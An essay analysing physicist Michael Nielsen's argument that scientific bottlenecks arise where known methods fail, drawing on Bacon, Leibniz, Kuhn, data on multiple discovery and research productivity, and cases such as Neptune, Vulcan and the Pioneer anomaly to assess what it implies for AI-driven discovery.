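# Why science gets stuck where known methods fail, and what this means for automating discovery

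## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers have asked for about four centuries whether scientists could make discoveries by following a fixed method. Francis Bacon hoped so in 1620, and Gottfried Leibniz sketched a plan for such a method in the 1670s. Later historians of science, including Thomas Kuhn, thought that the largest advances do not happen that way. The question now has practical importance because a machine can probably follow any method that people can write down, and AI systems already do some research work.

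The physicist Michael Nielsen made the sceptical case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published on 7 April 2026 as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen*. He argued that science always gets stuck where the methods that worked before no longer apply, and that no fixed procedure can get it past those points, so many people have to try different ideas.

Nielsen was a pioneer of quantum computing and co-wrote its standard textbook. He has also campaigned for open science, written a book on deep learning and become a research fellow at the Astera Institute. He works on metascience, the study of how science functions and how best to fund and organise it. In an oral history for the Caltech Heritage Project, he called metascience "not really quite a field at this point". Patel interviews researchers at length, often about AI. The argument takes up only a few sentences of their conversation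 and needs some explanation.

### The question behind it

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who acquired Newton's papers, found the same care and method in Newton's writings on esoteric subjects as in the *Principia*, and Patel wondered whether the same tastes had guided both. Einstein also seemed to him to have had aesthetic reasons for giving up the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. If a liking for economy and beauty points researchers the right way in every period and field, developers could build that liking into AI systems. It might be enough to guide them even where no experiment can quickly show whether a theory is right.

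Nielsen thought it would not be enough, because "where we always get bottlenecked is where the previous processes and heuristics don't apply". He argued that people are clever enough to study what has worked and apply it again, so they get stuck in new places instead of the old ones. People who want to reduce science to a process want a routine way to produce insight, he said, but nobody has one for the new sticking points. His examples of ideas that get science past such points were quantum mechanics and Darwin's realisation of how much natural selection could explain.

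Nielsen hedged all of this. He said the link between getting stuck and running out of methods holds "almost definitionally", that he was "overgeneralizing a bit", and that a researcher can do "a certain amount" of crank-turning. Earlier in the conversation he had stopped Patel over the word "process" because it suggests something set in advance. Lorentz, Poincaré and Michelson were outstanding physicists, but by his account none of them ever accepted the new picture of space and time that the rest of physics took from Einstein. If there were a standard procedure for settling such questions, it should have led them to accept Einstein's picture too.

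### Terms

Several of the words in this exchange have looser everyday senses, so it helps to fix them.

- A bottleneck is the step that limits how fast the whole of a piece of research, or a whole field, can advance. Nielsen's programmer friends once took three weeks to build a prototype; with AI they take three hours, and what they now run short of is good design ideas.
- A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding solutions that often works but carries no guarantee, such as preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data.
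- A known method is any procedure or heuristic that researchers in a field already have and know how to apply. X-ray diffraction, which biologists use to work out the structure of a protein, is one.
- A turn-the-crank process is a procedure fixed in advance that yields results without further judgement or new ideas. Long multiplication is the plainest case.
- A verification loop is the cycle of proposing an idea, testing it and learning from the result, with the time this takes. A programmer's test may run in seconds. Aristarchus put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC, and astronomers first measured the resulting shift in a star's position in 1838.
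- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards means training a model by rewarding outputs that an automatic check accepts. A model writes a program to sort a list, for instance, and earns a reward if the program passes its tests. (Patel, in a follow-up essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubts that such training can produce large conceptual breakthroughs.)

A research programme, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos used the term, is a series of theories with a shared core that supporters defend while they adjust the rest. For example, nineteenth-century physicists kept the ether but changed their account of how much of it a moving body drags along. The division of cognitive labour is how a community spreads its researchers over competing approaches to a problem, as when some laboratories look for a disease's cause in genes and others in infection.

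The remaining terms come mostly from work with AI. Recombination means solving a problem by combining existing ideas, without introducing a new concept. An example is applying a theorem from one branch of mathematics to a problem in another. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code or search. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof.

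### The argument in five steps

In these terms, Nielsen's argument is roughly as follows. He states the last step less directly than the others, in a later remark that AI already helps with one type of bottleneck but won't necessarily help with all of them.

1. Researchers know what has worked before, and they use it again. (A claim about the world.)
2. So they get stuck only where it does not work. (An inference, which Nielsen half treats as a definition.)
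3. In such a place there is no crank to turn. (True by definition.)
4. So many people must try different ideas. (An inference, which needs a further claim about the world.)
5. So automating the known methods will not remove every bottleneck. (An inference.)

The claim that researchers reuse what works is plausible for any field with textbooks, journals and a training system. It fits earlier centuries less well. Nielsen says later in the interview that before about 1700 a great deal of knowledge was lost, rediscovered and lost again. People who lose knowledge this way can easily get stuck on the same problem twice.

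The inference that they get stuck *only* where known methods fail matters more. It is true by definition, and so uninformative, if "bottleneck" simply means a place where known methods fail. But if the word means the step that limits the pace, the inference can be false, and one of Nielsen's own examples is evidence against it. AlphaFold, the AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on some 180,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, at a cost of several billion dollars. The experimenters had methods that worked, including X-ray diffraction, but were held up by the labour and expense of applying them so many times. So "always" is too strong, a possibility Nielsen allows for in his hedge about overgeneralizing. A safer version would cover only the bottlenecks that remain when money and labour are plentiful.

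The definition in the third step establishes only that nobody currently has a crank for the problem. It does not follow that no method could ever work there, or that AI cannot get past that point. Long multiplication was once a new idea, but people who learned it afterwards only needed to turn the crank.

Nielsen's answer also doesn't quite address Patel's question. Patel asked about tastes, and a taste favors one direction of search without guaranteeing a result, so it could still help where every fixed procedure has failed. Nielsen finds Newton's theory compelling because one set of ideas covers the planets, falling bodies and the tides, and a preference for that kind of unity might well have helped physicists after Newton. Nielsen does say that earlier heuristics fail at the sticking points along with earlier processes, but whether they fail has to be settled by the history of each case,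 not by definition.

Having many people try different ideas is only one possible remedy for a field without a working method. The field could also wait for better instruments, pay for more data, or leave one stubborn person to work on the problem for twenty years. Preferring variety assumes that nobody can tell beforehand which idea will succeed, and that the community can absorb the failures. Nielsen believes this and argues for it elsewhere in the interview, but it is an additional premise.

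A machine that only applies known methods will stop where those methods fail, so the conclusion about automation holds for such machines. It leaves open whether AI systems are among them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July 2026 an AI model settled a mathematical problem open since 1939, so answering this question requires evidence about what AI systems do.

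### Bacon, Leibniz and Kuhn

Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, accepted something close to the first half of the argument. In *Novum Organum* (1620), he wrote that it would be self-contradictory to expect anyone to do what nobody has yet done except by means that nobody has yet tried. But he drew a very different conclusion from it. He wanted a new method that would guide the mind from the outset and at every step, so that the business would "be done as if by machinery". His method starts from observations and works up gradually to wider laws, reaching the most general ones last. He thought it would make differences in talent matter much less, just as a compass lets an unsteady hand draw a perfect circle.

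Bacon also made a comparison that bears on Nielsen's remedy. He imagined men trying to move a huge obelisk with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, and when they fail again, they keep only the strong ones. A sober onlooker would think them madder at each stage, because what they lack is a machine. Nielsen also wants more people, but he wants them to try different things, while Bacon's men all push the same stone in the same way. The machine stands for a method, and Bacon and Nielsen differ on whether a method that solves one problem would also solve the next.

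The German philosopher and mathematician Leibniz asked why mathematicians agree so much more than other scholars do. In *The True Method*, a short essay probably from 1677, he answered that mathematics carries its own test. One can check that 1,677 times 365 makes 612,105 by casting out nines, without laying out 365 piles of stones. This means adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The two factors reduce to 3 and 5, whose product, 15, reduces to 6, and 612,105 also reduces to 6. The check misses some slips, such as two digits in the wrong order, but it needs only ink and paper. Experiments in physics are difficult and expensive, and Leibniz thought experiments in metaphysics were impossible without a miracle.

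Leibniz's solution was a language of symbols for all human thought, exact enough that people could test any reasoning by calculation. It was meant to produce discoveries as well as check them. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) quotes a passage in which he imagined a form of writing in which people could "calculate in every sort of matter and discover demonstrations". In the full title of another essay, *Discours touchant la methode de la certitude et l'art d'inventer*, he promises an end to disputes and great progress in a short time.

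Leibniz accepted that calculation could draw out only what observation had already supplied, although it could also show which experiments to do next. In *The True Method* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that it is unclear whether Leibniz considered how long the calculating would take. A proof can be easy to check and still be extremely hard to find. The P versus NP problem concerns this gap and asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Leibniz's point about the value of tests that are easy to run has lasted better than his language. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easy to check, which is much the same reason Leibniz gave for the success of mathematicians.

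Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, comes closest to Nielsen. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he separated normal science from revolutions. Normal science goes on under a paradigm, an accepted body of achievement that supplies scientists with puzzles and the tools to solve them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. Scientists usually know what the answer ought to look like, but Kuhn says the way to reach it "remains very much in doubt". So even normal science doesn't follow a fixed procedure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn was reacting against a picture of problem-solving as almost mechanical, and that he thought scientists work by analogy with problems they have already solved.

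Kuhn argues that normal research succeeds so regularly because scientists choose problems close to their existing techniques. This supports Nielsen's premise about reuse. It also suggests a possibility Nielsen leaves out, that a field could leave a hard problem alone for decades without anybody feeling stuck.

Sometimes scientists can no longer solve their puzzles with the existing rules. "Failure of existing rules is the prelude to a search for new ones," Kuhn writes in his chapter on crisis. Scientists first push the old rules harder to find out exactly where they fail. Then they try experiments just to see what will happen, and propose speculative theories that they can easily drop. Versions of the old theory multiply. By the early 1770s, there were almost as many accounts of phlogiston, the substance that chemists believed burning bodies give off, as there were chemists working on gases.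 This looks much like the many people trying different ideas that Nielsen recommends, though Kuhn is describing what scientists do in a crisis, not recommending it.

Kuhn thinks a crisis can end without a revolution. Scientists may shelve the problem for a later generation with better tools, or the old approach may solve it after all. Nor does a persistent problem always cause a crisis. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, and some people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the theory was right and the mathematics used to apply it was wrong. Until then, astronomers couldn't tell whether they needed new physics or better mathematics.

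Kuhn also noticed that his own scheme could be read as circular, with "revolution" meaning only whatever is not normal science. He answered by listing signs of breakdown that an observer can recognise whether or not a revolution follows. Rival versions of the theory multiply, scientists become willing to try anything and complain openly, and they start arguing about philosophy and fundamentals. Nielsen's use of "definitionally" is open to the same objection, and he offers no comparable list. Without one, people can easily claim that known methods fail on any hard problem, until someone solves it with a known method.

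## Why the problems left unsolved are those that known methods do not solve

Part of Nielsen's claim needs no evidence about science in particular, because it would hold for almost any activity in which people keep what works. People solve the problems they can, and the ones that remain are hard for them. This selection effect makes a field's open problems a biased sample of all the problems the field has dealt with.

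### A worked example

Suppose a field begins with 100 problems. Its researchers have one method, which solves 60 of them, and later they learn a second, which solves 25 more. The field is now stuck on the other 15, and known methods fail on all of them, even though researchers solved 85 problems routinely. If the two methods had solved 99 problems, or only 5, they would still fail on all those left over.

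So open problems will look non-routine even where most of the work is routine, and it would be a mistake to conclude from them that science as a whole is non-routine. The 15 unsolved problems also need not have anything in common except that the first two methods did not solve them. One may need a new concept, while another may need a third method that first-year students in another department learn.

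The 85% figure counts problems, not the time spent on them. A field can solve most of its problems by routine methods and still spend most of its time on the rest. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 85 are routine and take a month each, and researchers have put five years into each of the other 15. Routine work then accounts for 85 months out of 985, or about 9%.

The example also assumes that somebody has tried both methods on every problem. To relax this, let *p* be the share of problems that known methods can solve, and *q* the share of those that researchers have actually got round to solving. They have then solved a fraction *pq* of all the problems, and the share of open problems that really do resist known methods is

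(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

With *p* at 0.85, this share is 100% if *q* is 1, about 64% if *q* is 0.9, and 26% if *q* is 0.5. Nielsen's "always" therefore holds only if *q* is very close to 1, which is more plausible for a crowded field than for one with far more problems than researchers. AI systems have solved some neglected mathematical problems with techniques mathematicians already had, so *q* was evidently below 1 there.

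### Other reasons for being stuck

The claim is empirical only if a field can have a suitable method and still be stuck. Someone could defend the claim by counting a method as known for a problem only once a researcher has seen that it applies, but that would again make the claim true by definition.

Some problems stay unsolved because the technology or wealth needed to solve them doesn't exist yet. 4gravitons' *Bottlenecks, Known and Unknown*, a blog post by a theoretical physicist, gives examples. Victorian London had neither the technology nor the wealth to build a particle accelerator like Fermilab's, so nobody there could have found the top quark. Even if Newton had thought of general relativity, the telescopes of his day couldn't have shown its effect on Mercury's orbit. Machine learning took off when faster computers made some relatively old ideas practical.

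The table below lists more reasons, each with a sign that would point to it. Most of these signs appear only after someone has solved the problem, so they are of limited use to people who are still stuck.

| What is missing | Example | Sign that this was the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Data or instruments | The top quark, before large accelerators | Existing ideas succeed soon after the instrument arrives |
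| Money or computing power | Large-scale machine learning, before fast computers | A bigger budget is enough |
| Background knowledge | Natural selection, before geologists recognised the Earth's age | Several people succeed independently once the knowledge spreads |
| Attention | Quantum computing in the 1950s | The first serious attempts succeed |
| A method | Special relativity, while physicists kept the ether | Well-equipped experts try the standard approaches for years and fail |

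Nielsen's claim is true and informative to the extent that real cases fall in the last row. His own field, quantum computing, may not belong there. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that John von Neumann, who did pioneering work on computers and wrote an important book on quantum mechanics, could have invented quantum computing in the 1950s. The founding papers, by Richard Feynman and David Deutsch, came in the 1980s. By then personal computers had got many more people interested in computation, and physicists had learned to trap single ions and manipulate single quantum states. Hardly anyone had posed the problem before then, so no known method had failed to solve it.

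Lack of attention can be harder to see than this. According to 4gravitons, theoretical physicists often don't know which calculation will explain what they want to understand, so they do the easy ones and have to decide whether a hard one is worth the trouble. As computing improves, more calculations become easy enough to try. The calculations physicists set aside may never appear on a list of open problems.

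A method can also be known in one place and unknown in another. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a problem that stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. As the Cold War ended, he was able to ask a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Until then, the problem would have looked like one that known methods could not solve.

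Which obstacle matters most depends on the field. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, divides the obstacles into insight, routine labour, experiments and data, capital, and verification, which includes regulation. He guesses that insight and routine labour make up perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics. In commercial aviation, he thinks AI could address only about 30% of what slows progress, because people still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests and persuade regulators. By Amdahl's law, the steps AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. The percentages are illustrative, but the contrast between the two fields is surely right.

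Spescha (2026), in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, attributes the difference in speed mainly to testing. Researchers who study small physical objects can run many quick, cheap trials in parallel, and can find and correct errors in the apparatus. Researchers who study whole economies or societies mostly have to work with data, which arrive slowly and are harder to check. If he is right, researchers in a slow science may have plenty of ideas and methods and still be unable to tell which ideas are correct. He bases this on a comparison of how the sciences work, and doesn't measure how much of the difference in speed testing explains.

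### Simultaneous discovery

Missing background knowledge is especially hard to detect because people seldom realize they lack it. The main evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time.

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are the standard example. Darwin published *The Origin of Species* in 1859, 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, though natural selection seems a much easier idea. The biologist Thomas Huxley thought he had been extremely stupid not to think of it himself. Animal breeders had long known that selection works. The Roman poet Lucretius had written of species that failed to fit their surroundings, but on Patel's reading he imagined them being weeded out only once, in the distant past, and had no notion of common descent.

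Geologists supplied at least one idea that the theory of evolution needed. In the 1830s Charles Lyell argued that the Earth was enormously old, and Darwin read him closely. Nielsen points out that if the Earth were only about 6,000 years old, as Bishop Ussher's chronology held, evolution would have had to be fast enough for people to see it within a lifetime, and nobody did. After Lyell's work, Darwin had written an essay on natural selection by 1844, and Wallace reached the same idea independently and sent it to him. Patel also credits fossils and the voyages that showed naturalists how species vary from place to place. Nielsen agrees that beliefs about the age of the Earth held the theory back and says he doesn't know whether anything else did.

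The discovery of natural selection by Darwin and Wallace is a less tidy example than it looks in a list of multiple discoveries. A joint paper in 1858 put Wallace's account beside extracts from Darwin's essay, but according to *Multiple discovery*, neither its public reading nor its publication attracted interest. Both men had the principle, but only Darwin wrote the *Origin*, which required years of collecting evidence of how much natural selection explains.

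In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent invention. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is, though nobody can know this in advance. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle made independently by more than one person, so it is the ones made only once that need explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's results, for instance, remained unknown after his death until other people rediscovered them.

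According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics reply that this does not explain discoveries made only once. Lemley partly answers them for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that inventions truly made only once often came from an accident or an experimental error.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He adds that these conditions are still poorly identified. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make success likely. Merton describes a genius as someone who makes alone the discoveries that would otherwise take a considerable number of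 lesser scientists. A large community can therefore be likely to find an idea that any one of its members is unlikely to find.

Chance might also produce such coincidences, as the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in a 1979 paper. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare events. The probability that exactly *k* people succeed is

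*e*<sup>−*μ*</sup> *μ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

where *μ* is the average number of successes per discovery. With *μ* at 1, nobody makes about 37% of the discoveries within reach, one person makes another 37%, and two or more people make the remaining 26%. Simonton found that the recorded numbers of doubles, triples and larger groups fit this pattern well. If so, a long list of multiples is compatible with many discoveries going unmade, and Ogburn and Thomas were too quick to speak of inevitability.

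Such lists can't show how common multiples are, because they don't come from a complete survey. Clancy collects attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%. A study of protein structures, a field whose database records nearly every finished project, found a rate of 2.9%. For US patents, the rate is at most 0.02%. Clancy calculates that if the risk stays at 2 to 3% a year, an abandoned idea has a 54 to 67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years.

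In a model like Simonton's, a rate of 2.5% corresponds to a *μ* of about 0.05. Taken literally, for every discovery made, about 20 others equally within reach go unmade over the same period. Nobody can count the unmade discoveries, and the model treats all discoveries as equally likely, so the number deserves little weight. Still, it suggests that *q* is well below 1 for ordinary problems.

Important problems are different, at least when people recognize their importance. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance that someone makes such a discovery is 10% each year, as Clancy supposes, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years falls to 12%. He concludes that the ideas most likely to be lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

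In several famous cases, researchers working on a big, visible problem seem to have lacked the necessary background knowledge, and once it was available, more than one person had the idea. These simultaneous discoveries are evidence against the view that progress on such problems depends on one rare idea. Nielsen's advice to have many people try different things fits better where nobody can yet tell that an idea will matter.

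### Falling research productivity

If researchers solve the easier problems first, later ones should cost more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for several industries. They define research productivity as

growth rate / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate.

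"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is best known for the case of Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by 35% a year. Chip makers kept this up from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed 18 times as much research effort. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, an average of 6.8% a year. The factor for the whole industry ranges from 8 to 26, depending on how much of each company's research is counted. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease.

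These findings fit the selection effect only loosely. In the worked example, known methods either solve a problem or don't, whereas chip makers kept making progress but paid more and more for each doubling. The data don't show how much of the advance came from new ideas and how much from applying old ones at greater expense, so we can't use them to determine whether chip makers were short of methods or money.

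The conclusion also depends on what "harder" means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is odd to expect, because each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together. Over the 43 years in question, doubling every two years multiplies density by about 3 million. Measured by transistors added per researcher instead of percentage growth, productivity has risen by a factor of roughly 165,000. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. They use percentages because economic growth is measured that way, which is reasonable for economists, but it means that their result isn't a direct count of ideas.

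In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), Benjamin Jones (not Bloom's co-author, Charles Jones) offers one explanation for the decline. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited speed, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists need to work in teams. For example, one researcher had the idea for the microprocessor, but he and his first collaborator needed a third man who knew how to turn their design into a working chip.

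Jones tested this on 2.1 million US patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, who were not a random sample, age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch fields between consecutive patents. In fields with more accumulated knowledge, teams were larger and inventors were more specialised, but inventors were no older at their first invention. Jones explains this last result by arguing that people avoid fields that require extra years of study unless the pay makes up for it, so where there is more to learn, each person learns a narrower part.

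*Against the burden of knowledge* argues that something is getting harder, but perhaps not finding ideas. The obstacles may lie between an idea and a finished product, or in wasteful research institutions. This is a fair criticism of reading Bloom's ratio as a fact about ideas alone. It applies less to Jones's evidence, which concerns inventors directly. Jones's evidence also adds a way of being stuck that resembles Diaconis's, in which the community has all the methods a problem needs but no single member knows enough of them.

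### Whether new fields make up for old ones

Nielsen compares the usual argument for diminishing returns to a wedding buffet with thirty desserts. Guests take the best ones first, so the choice gets steadily worse unless someone keeps bringing out new desserts. He says new fields replenish science in this way. Computer science, for example, came out of rather esoteric questions in logic and the philosophy of mathematics, and suddenly 21-year-olds could make major breakthroughs. He objects that Bloom and colleagues follow one narrow measure in each case, so they miss GPUs, the chips that run many calculations in parallel.

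He acknowledges the slowdown. In 2018 he and Patrick Collison, co-founder of Stripe, wrote that science "has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent", a passage reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. UnHerd quotes them as blaming too much concentration on established fields and hoping that new fields would multiply. In the interview he still sees some diminishing returns, but doubts that they are intrinsic. Changes in institutions once set off a burst of progress, and another outside change might do so again.

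Bloom and colleagues anticipated the point about new fields. They note that each line of research may become less productive over time while new ones replace it, as electricity replaced steam power and semiconductors and gene editing came later. If so, research productivity should hold steady for the economy as a whole. They find that it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, because US research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. This answers much of the complaint about GPUs, since whatever they add to the economy's efficiency should appear in the total. But the data end in 2014, before most of the recent growth in AI, and they don't capture progress in a new field that has led to no products.

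Citation records avoid that last difficulty. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* describes a score that is high when later papers cite a work without also citing its sources, a sign that the work has made them obsolete. The average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0, and it fell in every other field too. In Marketplace's *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023), one of the researchers says that the similar rate of decline across fields surprised them. If the only cause were that the easy discoveries had gone, young fields should be doing better than old ones. The similar decline therefore makes the buffet a poor explanation, but it also gives little support to Nielsen's view, because new fields haven't kept the average up.

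The evidence from prizes is more mixed. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that before the 1970s about 90% of the papers behind Nobel prizes were less than twenty years old, and that by 2015 the share was close to 50%. But a growing backlog of prizeworthy discoveries could also cause this trend. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of prizewinning discoveries. According to Clancy's summary, physicists preferred the work of the 1910s to the 1930s, while in chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century did better than those from the first. Quality in those two fields has held up, but with far more scientists at work.

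On this evidence, Nielsen is right that new fields open and that we can infer little about science as a whole from a decline within one field. But the new fields haven't opened fast enough, or been large enough, to keep the return on research effort from falling.

His point about new fields also limits his claim about bottlenecks. When a field has just opened, few people have tried anything, *q* is close to zero, and newcomers can solve many of the open problems with methods they already know. Nielsen chose quantum computing in 1992, when by his account almost nobody was working on it, because he read the early papers and saw that he could make progress.

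## Why no rule says in advance which idea will succeed

Nielsen argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody can tell beforehand which idea will work, and his main evidence was the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that neither planet moved quite as Newton's theory predicted, and both times they proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They were right about Uranus but wrong about Mercury, and Nielsen concluded that "a priori, you can't tell which of these is the thing to do".

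He and Patel tell several other stories to make the same point. Historians' accounts are often less tidy, and their corrections don't all favour the same side.

### One method, two outcomes

Astronomers had several explanations for why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote a list by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier: the ether might be slowing Uranus, Uranus might have a large moon, an unknown planet might be disturbing its orbit, or the law of gravitation might not hold strictly so far from the Sun. Friedrich Bessel had suggested in the 1820s that gravity acts differently on different bodies, but experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s, according to Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where a new planet would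 have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's position.

The point in Mercury's oval orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. Seen from Earth, it moves about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In Berche and Medina's breakdown, the slow change in the direction of Earth's axis accounts for about 5,026 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for about 531. That leaves 43, less than 1% of the total.

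Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859, putting it at 38 arcseconds. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, astronomers thought this was wonderful news because an unexplained motion suggested there was something to discover. Le Verrier was more careful at first than the usual story suggests. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) explains that he doubted a single planet was the cause, because it would have needed about as much mass as Mercury and people would probably have noticed anything so bright during eclipses. He preferred a ring of small bodies. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him, came away convinced, and named the planet Vulcan.

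Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again. At the eclipse of 1878 James Watson reported two unknown objects near the Sun and Lewis Swift reported another, but the positions they reported didn't agree, so they probably hadn't found any planets. In 1908 cameras from the Lick Observatory recorded 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, and astronomers identified every one.

Others tried changing the law of gravity. Newton's force falls off as 1/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the distance, and in 1894 Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent gave the wrong motion for the Moon. Hugo von Seeliger's explanation, clouds of dust near the Sun, satisfied some astronomers. In November 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, without adjusting any number to fit.

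In hindsight, Mercury's position was a clue, because it is the planet nearest the Sun, where gravity is strongest and Newton's theory is least accurate. But in 1859 nobody had a theory that predicted Newton's would fail there, and some of Le Verrier's contemporaries had expected it to fail far from the Sun, near Uranus.

The method also had a third outcome, in which astronomers found a planet that wasn't the cause of what they were trying to explain. Late in the nineteenth century they suspected that another planet was disturbing Uranus, and the search led to Pluto. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) explains that Pluto turned out to have far too little mass to affect Uranus noticeably.

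### An exception with a dull cause

Pioneer 10 and 11 are space probes that NASA launched in the early 1970s. Their radio signals showed that both were slowing down slightly more than expected, as if pulled towards the Sun with an extra acceleration of 8.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres per second squared. Gravity at the Earth's surface is about eleven billion times stronger. Many people thought the law of gravity was breaking down in the outer solar system. *Search for a Solution of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2007) compared the problem with Neptune and Vulcan, and said there was no longer any doubt that the effect was physical.

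Waste heat was an obvious possible cause. A probe that radiates more heat in one direction than another gets a tiny push the opposite way. But Anderson, Lau and colleagues concluded in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly* that the data didn't support the thermal models proposed up to then. The heat came from plutonium with a half-life of 87.74 years, so any push from it should have faded. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* notes that 11.5 years of data showed no sign of a thermal cause, but 30 years of data might, because the plutonium would have lost about 21% of its strength. Over 11.5 years it loses only about 9%, which is easy to miss when the acceleration is uncertain by 15%.

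In *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly* (2012), Slava Turyshev, a former co-author of Anderson's, worked with Toth and colleagues to recover the probes' full telemetry and build a computer model of Pioneer 10 from old blueprints. In the model, which had about 3,300 surfaces, uneven heat loss accounted for about 80% of the observed acceleration, and the remaining 20% was within the margin of error. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) gives a thermal share of only 12%, the average of two other estimates. The 2012 result deserves more weight because it uses the actual flight temperatures and agrees with a separate estimate from the radio data.

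Nielsen says that 99.9% of apparent exceptions end like this one, though he doesn't offer a count. If he is even roughly right, someone who assumed that every anomaly has a dull cause would be right about 999 out of a thousand and wrong about the one that leads to a new theory, but nobody has a rule for picking out that one in advance.

Physicists face the same choice today with dark matter. Galaxies rotate as if they contained much more matter than anyone can see. There may be unseen matter, as with Neptune, or the theory of gravity may need changing, as with Mercury. *Dark Matter* (2024) draws this comparison and notes that no convincing change to gravity has yet reproduced all the anomalies. This evidence about galaxies is a reason to favour unseen matter, while the history shows only that both kinds of answer are possible.

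### Parallax and the size of the stars

Patel's second theme is that tests of a correct idea can be "extremely long and weirdly hostile". As he tells it, the Athenians dismissed Aristarchus's Sun-centred theory because it implied a yearly shift in the stars, called parallax, that nobody saw. The test took 2,000 years, until astronomers detected parallax in 1838.

*Aristarchus and the heliocentric theory* (2024), on the blog Kiwi Hellenist, gives a different account. Aristotle had raised the parallax objection decades before Aristarchus, who answered that the stars are so far away that the shift is too small to see. Aristarchus's theory faded because his writings on it disappeared and because Earth-centred models predicted the planets' movements better. For most of the 2,000 years, hardly anyone tried to carry out the test.

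A stronger example came later. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, working before the telescope, could have detected a parallax of about one arcminute, or 60 arcseconds, and found none. To the naked eye, stars also seemed to him to have a width of about one arcminute. A star's parallax is the angle that the distance from the Earth to the Sun would fill if someone looked back from the star, so

true width of star / Earth–Sun distance = apparent width / parallax

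The star appears one arcminute wide and its parallax is smaller than that, so it must be wider than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is more than 100 times the Sun's width. Brahe thought this absurd and preferred a system in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

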